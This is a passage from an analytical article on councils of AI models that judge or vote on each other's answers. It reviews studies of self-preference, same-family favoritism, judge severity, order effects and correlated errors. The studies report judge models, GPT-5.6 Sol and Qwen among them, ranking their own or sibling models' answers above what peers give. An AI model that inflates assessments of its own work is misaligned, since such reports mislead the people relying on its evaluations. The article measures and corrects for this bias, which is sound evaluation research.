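| GPT-5.6 | 7.98 | +1.32 | 8.24 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.64 | −0.55 | 6.53 |

GPT-5.6's gap is almost five times that of Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 was also the most generous judge, giving its peers an average of 8.29, while Opus 5 was the harshest, at 7.40. By a joint estimate of quality and severity, GPT-5.6 is about 0.37 points more generous than average and Opus 5 about 0.35 points less. After correcting for this, self-preference is 0.86 points for GPT-5.6 and 0.71 for Opus 5, so most of the difference between them disappears. These estimates are rough because they come from only five judges and assume that each judge is equally generous to every answer.

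For the same reason, a gap near zero doesn't mean a model is impartial. A harsh judge can have a negative gap and still score its own answers higher than equally good answers from others.

Margalit and colleagues found that models with better answers tended to give lower scores (a correlation of −0.685). This alone doesn't show that stronger models are harsher, because the average score the best model gives leaves out its own answers, which are the best ones. If all twelve judges were accurate and equally severe, the correlation would be −1, even though their averages would differ only slightly. The estimates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 correct for this and still show a clear difference in severity.

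### How a model can rank itself low and still be biased

Rankings avoid the problem of severity because every judge has to use each place exactly once. Ansari and colleagues therefore based their main measure on ranks. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

This is the average rank the other judges give a model's answer minus the rank the model gives it. It is positive if the model ranks its own answer closer to first than the other judges do on average.

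The table shows the results for the 620 clinical questions. The ranks are calculated from the published averages. The advantages are taken directly from the paper and include a small correction for answer order.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Own-answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
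| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers about sixth of eight on average, while the other judges ranked them between sixth and seventh. Qwen therefore overrated its answers, although it would appear to show little self-preference on a plurality ballot. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, so most of its votes for itself would be deserved.

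The average advantage of 1.22 positions can be checked against the ranks expected without bias. If authorship had no influence, the eight judges would give their own answers an average rank of 4.5, for the same reason that four unbiased agents vote for themselves 25% of the time on average. The judges actually gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4, about 1.07 positions better. The other 0.15 of the advantage arises because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes others down, which worsens the ranks those answers get from their peers.

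Showing the names of the models that wrote the answers didn't increase the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average advantage was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names visible. Claude Opus 5 was the only judge with a statistically significant decrease. In the live votes on science questions, by contrast, GPT-5 voted for itself more often when names were visible. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the effect of names may not generalize from one council to another.

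The five scoring criteria in the prompt didn't explain the bias either. When judges ranked answers to 100 questions without the criteria, the average advantage was 1.26 positions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a similar improvement, 1.31 positions, but longer answers may have been more complete, so this isn't necessarily a bias.

The researchers also had the models interview a simulated patient in 200 scenarios, then rank the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average advantage models gave their own conversations was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first after two turns and last after eight. Its own ranking of them fell too, but it placed them higher than the other judges did at every length, so quality and self-preference can change separately.

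No physicians' verdicts are available yet, which is the main gap in this evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol may be right about some of its own answers when the other seven judges are wrong. Some of the judges also belong to the same model families and may favor each other. Each model answered every question only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with new answers.

### Are peers' scores more accurate than self-scores?

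The main evidence for excluding self-scores comes from another test by Margalit and colleagues. The same twelve models answered 264 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, and justified each choice in two or three sentences. The judges scored these answers without seeing the answer key or being told which model wrote each answer. Across the twelve models, the average score from peers correlated at 0.904 with the share of correct answers, while the self-score correlated at only 0.538.

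Peer scores were therefore a much better indicator of which models were accurate. They also correlated strongly with accuracy (0.873) on 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K.

But self-preference isn't the only possible reason the self-scores are weaker. Each peer average combines eleven judges, whose differences in severity and random errors partly cancel out. Each self-score comes from one judge, so a model's apparent accuracy depends on how harshly it scores. A model may also repeat its own mistake when it scores its answer. It would be fairer to compare each self-score with a single peer's score.

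The test also compares the wrong two options for a council. A council that keeps self-scores doesn't use them alone, but averages them with everyone else's. Suppose the self-scores and peer averages vary equally across the twelve models, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The correlation between the full average and accuracy is then

$$\frac{11 \times 0.904 + 0.538}{\sqrt{11^2 + 1 + 22\rho}}.$$

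The two published correlations imply that $\rho$ is between 0.13 and 0.85, so the result with self-scores included is between 0.88 and 0.94. Excluding them gives 0.904, which could be slightly better or slightly worse. In a group this large, the weakness of self-scores is a poor guide to the benefit of removing them.

### How much the order changes

If $P_j$ is the average from an answer's peers and $\Delta_j$ is its self-minus-peer gap, the average of all $N$ scores is

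$$P_j + \frac{\Delta_j}{N}.$$

With twelve models, a one-point difference in the self-minus-peer gap therefore changes the result by only 0.08 points.

Margalit and colleagues define this full average but publish only a ranking that excludes self-scores. The top two models in their main test were nearly tied, so a small difference between their gaps could have changed the winner. The raw data are public, so readers can check this.

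In the five-model test, Opus 5 ranks first with or without self-scores. GPT-5.6 rises from fourth to third when its self-score counts, overtaking Fable 5 by about 0.03 points. Such a change in rank is usually a reason to exclude self-scores, but here excluding them makes the comparison between GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 less accurate. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 by 0.89 points without self-scores and 0.68 with them, while a joint estimate of quality and judging severity gives a lead of 0.71. Excluding self-scores helps Opus 5 because its harsh scores then lower only the other models' averages, and this distorts the lead more than the difference in self-preference does when self-scores are included.

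An earlier test by the company had closer results. In *Claude Fable 5 beat everyone and lost* (2026), four models scored one another on 80 questions, and their peers gave GPT-5.6 8.52 points, Kimi K3 8.39 and Fable 5 8.38. Fable 5 scored itself 0.61 points higher than its peers did, so counting self-scores would raise its average by 0.15 points, slightly more than its distance from first place. Whether it would have won depends on GPT-5.6's score for itself, which the company didn't publish. Fable 5 lost more points by returning four blank answers, which the judges scored at about 1 out of 10. The company estimates that without them it would have come first, with about 8.8 points.

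In the medical rankings, removing each model's rank of itself moves GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. The other six places stay the same, and Claude Opus 5 wins by a wide margin either way. Even Sol's self-ranking advantage of almost three positions affected only one of eight ballots.

Zhao and colleagues likewise found that excluding self-judgments left the ranking of their 20 models broadly the same. With 20 judges, even the 21 extra points that Llama 3 8B gave itself would raise its overall score by only about one point. The choice of reference model may have mattered more. Qwen1.5-110B unexpectedly beat GPT-4o, and the researchers suspect that comparing every answer with one from a smaller Qwen model gave it an advantage.

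All of these recounts rank models over many questions, while a voting system chooses a winner on each question. A model can keep its place on a leaderboard even if self-scores change the winner on many questions, because the changes that help it can offset those that hurt it. Self-scores also carry more weight in small councils.

To measure the effect on winners, researchers would have to determine the winner for each question with and without self-scores. On questions with a gold label, such as those from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, they could also check whether the winner without self-scores was correct more often. They could repeat the count for groups of three or four drawn from the twelve models in *Agents-as-Peers*, without collecting new answers or scores.

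## Panels drawn from other models

Excluding self-votes limits each author's influence on its own result, but the authors still decide among themselves. Using an outside panel removes the authors from the vote, which also makes the procedure impartial.

A panel of other models can either judge the candidates or answer the question independently. Judges read the candidates and vote on them or score them. They can assess open-ended work such as an essay, but they may prefer the style of a related model. Independent solvers never see the candidates, so they can't favor one for its style. Each solver works out its own answer, and a program returns the candidate that matches the most solvers. This method requires answers that a program can compare for a match.

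### An early panel of judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual single judge, GPT-4, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In one test, the judges compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer, and the majority decided whether each was correct. The researchers measured agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.763 on one set of questions, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, and the gaps on two other sets were smaller. The panel also cost about an eighth as much to run.

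Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its kappa on the first set rose to 0.725.

Bias was tested by comparing the accuracy each judge reported for each model with the accuracy humans reported. The panel's errors varied least between models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. On one dataset, models received their most inflated scores when they judged themselves.

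However, the models under evaluation included the panel's members and larger models from the same families, so the panel wasn't strictly an outside one. Only the two Mistral models came from a family with no judge on the panel. In a majority vote of three, a judge's verdict on its own answer affects the result only if the other two judges disagree with each other, so the panel reduced the effect of self-preference but didn't remove it.

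### Same-family preference

*Who Judges Matters* measures what remains when no judge assesses its own text. The researchers used judges and candidates from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family's judge compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. An answer earned 1 point if the judge picked it in both orders and half a point if the judge's pick changed with the order.

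The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the other three reflects answer quality as well as any bias. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%, while Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. By this measure Qwen's judge seems heavily biased and Yi's doesn't, but Qwen also wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so even a fair judge would have supported Qwen more.

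Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gives candidate family $c$. The researchers split it into

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the strength of the candidate's answers and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Each judge's support for the four families averages 0.5, because every comparison divides one point between two answers. The obvious gap for family $f$ is therefore

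$$P(f,f) - \frac{2 - P(f,f)}{3} = \frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}).$$

A judge's support for its own family $f$ includes the family's strength $b_f$, so a strong family looks biased even if $\gamma_{ff}$ is zero. To correct for this, one keeps the candidate fixed and compares judges, subtracting the other three judges' average support for $f$ from the support from $f$'s own judge. The strength cancels out, leaving $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

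| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Obvious gap | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

Each of the four model families received more support from its own judge than from the other judges. Yi's judge was as biased as Qwen's, but the bias had been hard to see because Yi's answers were weaker.

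The average lift was 6.7 points, which slightly overstates how much a judge adds to its own family's scores. Judges gave their own families 55.1% of the points on average, where 50% would be neutral. The rest of the lift comes from the other judges, which lower a candidate's score by favoring their own families.

Differences in answer quality don't seem to explain the preference. Two human annotators independently agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, for 266 of 400 pairs, and accounting for their verdicts left the family effect almost unchanged. The size of the effect does depend on which judges are included, and without Qwen's judge the average lift was only 3.7 points.

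Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges typically gave each token a probability of about 50% in their own family's text, compared with 25% in other families' text. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since judges may find some text both more predictable and better for the same reason.

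The choice of judges also affected individual results. The researchers used a panel with one judge from each family as their reference, so that biases toward the two candidates could partly offset each other. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from the reference panel for 18.5% of pairs. Not all of these changes are due to favoritism, because removing any one family from the reference panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. The researchers didn't test whether the changes made the results less accurate.

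### Order effects are a separate problem

The same judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Random inconsistency can't produce such a high rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time reverses its verdict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Gemma's judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which suggests it mostly picked whichever answer came first.

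Taking judges from other families doesn't reduce the advantage an answer gets from being shown first. Showing every pair in both orders cancels that advantage, but it also turns each reversed verdict into a tie, which hides any family preference on that pair. On pairs where the judges were consistent, the average lift was 21.1 points. The consistent verdicts come disproportionately from certain judges, especially Qwen's, so this figure isn't a better estimate of the bias.

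### Why barring self-votes isn't enough

Barring self-votes removes only the author's vote, so another model from the same developer can still support the answer. Suppose a council that bars self-votes has two models from one developer, A1 and A2, and two unrelated models, B and C. If all four voted on merit, A1, A2 and C would vote for B's answer and B would vote for A1's, so B would win 3–1. If A1 and A2 vote for each other instead, A1 wins with two votes, one from A2 and one from B.

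In the clinical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, the eight judges were two models from each of four families. On average, the two judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 positions higher than the other six did. The researchers caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't separate self-preference from favor toward a sibling, the other model in the family. But combining it with the 1.22-position advantage that models gave their own answers makes it possible to estimate the sibling effect.

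Let $x$ be the number of positions by which an author ranks its own answer higher than the six judges from other families do, and let $y$ be the number by which the author's sibling ranks that answer higher than those six do. The family average is $(x+y)/2 = 1.27$. The 1.22 figure compares the author with all seven other judges, including the sibling, so $x - y/7 = 1.22$. If both averages weight the eight models equally, $x$ is about 1.4 and $y$ about 1.2, so on average siblings favored an answer almost as much as its author did.

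Together, the author and its sibling improve an answer's average rank by about 0.32 positions. Excluding the author's own rank reduces this to 0.17, so about half of the family's influence remains.

Two other studies found similar results but gave less detail. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and found that Qwen-based judges favored other Qwen-based models in 9 of 12 pairings. *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly more lenient toward their own family's answers on child safety, after correcting for each judge's severity and each model's quality. That result may include cases where judges assessed their own answers.

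A council of GPT, Claude and Gemini models needs judges from outside all three families to avoid judges favoring their own family's answers. Using one judge from each family balances the biases only if they are equally strong, but in *Who Judges Matters* they ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

### Panels that solve the problem themselves

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write twelve candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. A program gave each candidate one point for every solver with an equivalent final answer and returned the candidate with the most points.

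Liu compared this with two ways for Qwen to choose by itself. In self-consistency, the program returns the most common answer among the twelve. In self-scoring, Qwen rates each candidate from 0 to 10 and the program returns the highest-rated one. The last column shows how often at least one of the twelve was correct, which is the upper limit on the accuracy of any selection method.

| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Solver panel | Limit |
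|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME-2024, the panel selected a correct answer on all 17 problems where at least one candidate was correct. Self-consistency did so on 11 and self-scoring on 9. AIME-2024 is a small sample of 30 problems, but the panel also had a clear lead on the much larger OlympiadBench. On GPQA-Diamond, its lead over self-consistency could be due to chance.

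Self-scoring did poorly because Qwen couldn't distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones. The results aren't evidence of self-preference, since Qwen wrote all twelve candidates and there were no other model's answers to compare them with.

The panel also had an advantage over any judge because it made three new attempts at each problem. When Qwen and the three other models each attempted the AIME-2024 problems once, their most common answer was correct 70.0% of the time, above the 56.7% maximum possible when choosing among Qwen's candidates. When the solvers are this good and the user only needs a final answer, it may be better to return the panel's answer than to use it to pick a candidate.

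A solver panel can also reject a good answer that none of its members would have found. In the live vote on science questions, only Claude noticed that a bright star would saturate the telescope's detector. Claude's explanation might persuade a judge that reads it, but a solver would never see it.

Matching answers is harder for open-ended work. Liu extended the method to code by running the programs on the same inputs and treating two programs as equivalent if they gave the same outputs, but essays can't be checked this way. When all the models' programs behaved alike, the selected program passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split.

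### What the generator ablation tests

Liu also ran the selection without any influence from Qwen, the model that generated the candidates. Accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points on any of the seven benchmarks. This is not evidence that removing self-votes makes little difference.

But the ablation removed a tie-break, not a vote by Qwen. Although the description of the setup lists Qwen as a panel member, it only helped break ties, according to the description of the ablation. If two candidates matched equally many solvers, the program chose the answer that appeared more often among the twelve.

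Qwen wrote every candidate, so even the tie-break couldn't favor it over another model. Testing self-votes would require candidates from several models and a recount without each author's vote. A solver panel is poorly suited to this test because a model that solves the same problem again will often reach its earlier answer, and would then support its own candidate even without self-preference.

### When every solver makes the same mistake

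A unanimous panel can still be wrong. Liu calls the share of questions on which all solvers agree on the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors. For a panel of $M$ solvers, the formula is

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

Here $a$ is the solvers' average accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. The product is the probability that all of them are wrong. Finally, $s$ is the probability that a solver gives the most common wrong answer when it is wrong.

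Suppose three solvers are each 80% accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and half of all wrong answers are the common one. Then $k$ is 1, and all three are wrong with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.733 = 0.088.$$

They all give the common wrong answer with probability $0.5^3 = 0.125$. The floor is $0.088 \times 0.125 = 0.011$, or about 1.1% of questions. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 0.1%.

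The formula assumes one dominant wrong answer, which doesn't fit every test. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, the formula predicted a floor of 41.1%, but the actual floor was 14.3%. A version that allows for several common wrong answers predicted 15.5%.

On GPQA-Diamond, the four models agreed on an answer that was graded as wrong for 6 of the 198 questions, or 3.0%. Liu checked these and found that two were correct but in a format the grading program didn't recognize. In one of the remaining four, all the models gave an energy as 1900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. In another, they all made the same modeling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

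The floor is much lower than the panel's total error rate because it leaves out questions on which the models disagree. The four models were unanimous on only about 26 of the GPQA-Diamond questions. They were wrong on six of these, a high error rate for answers that a user would be inclined to trust.

The GPQA-Diamond scores are also far below the 87.4% from the live vote on the same benchmark. The numerical answers suggest that Liu's models may have had to answer without seeing the options, so the 3.0% may not apply to the multiple-choice version.

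### Do other families make different mistakes?

Liu attributes the panel's advantage to its models making different mistakes. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families. Using other models clearly helps more than asking the same model again, but the further benefit of using other families is much less certain.

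The gap between 0.52 and 0.47 depends on AIME-2024, a test with only 30 problems, where the correlation was 0.66 within the Qwen family and 0.41 across families. Across the other four benchmarks, both averages are 0.49. On three of those four, models from different families had slightly more similar errors than the Qwen models did.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested nine small models on 1,560 mostly multiple-choice questions and found no benefit from using different model families. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time if they shared a lineage and 43.9% if they didn't. After subtracting the agreement expected by chance, the figures were 10.3 and 11.6 percentage points.

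This doesn't directly contradict Liu's averages, because Liu measured whether models fail on the same questions, while Rozza and colleagues measured whether models that both fail choose the same wrong answer. Two models could fail on exactly the same questions and never choose the same wrong answer. Both kinds of similarity raise the shared-error floor, the first through $\rho$ and the second through $s$.

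The models in Rozza and colleagues' pool had at most three billion parameters, and some were barely better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Their definition of lineage also seems narrow. Judging by the number of same-lineage pairs, they appear to have counted Qwen3 as unrelated to the five Qwen2.5 models, which could hide some similarity between related models.

Stronger models from different families also make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority judgment of 100 human annotators as correct. Errors were only slightly more similar within families than across them. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair, with an error correlation of 0.60.

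Two studies of models that work with images found larger differences. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models, and *FORUM* (2026) tested groups of models on finding the object that a phrase describes.

| Study | Error correlation within families | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *FORUM* | 0.62 | 0.47 |

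In *FORUM*, combining three models from different families improved on their average individual score by 5.4 points, compared with 2.5 for three Qwen models. Family diversity can therefore help, but a correlation of about 0.5 across families is far from independence. Some of that correlation comes from questions that are hard for every model, not from shared misconceptions.

Kohli calculated what such correlations cost a panel. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

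$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with equally similar errors could never raise it above 2.6. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered it to 1.9, and asking all nine to reason before answering also lowered it to 1.9.

One reason may be that good models are becoming alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models and found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Councils tend to use the strongest models available, so their members are likely to make similar errors.

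### Choosing a panel

A panel whose members make similar errors can do worse than its best member. In Kohli's tests, the panel's majority was about as accurate as the best judge on one dataset (72.0% and 71.8%) and less accurate on another (77.7% and 84.2%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports a majority less accurate than the best model (84.3% and 90.5%) when 15 models answered legal questions. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. To use the best model instead of a panel, a designer needs questions with gold labels to identify it.

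Another option is to remove judges that make similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), removing one such group corrected 150 of 319 wrong majority verdicts. This figure doesn't show how many correct verdicts the same change would have overturned.

Knowing who developed a judge helps predict whether it may favor a candidate, but is less helpful for predicting whether it will repeat the candidate's mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. The most helpful second judge in that study was a smaller Qwen model checking a larger one, which raised accuracy by 10 points. The researchers tested only six combinations, so this doesn't establish that models from the same family check each other well. But it is a reason to measure error correlations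 directly, on the kind of question the council will face. Liu's estimates were usable with 198 labeled questions and fairly precise with 500.
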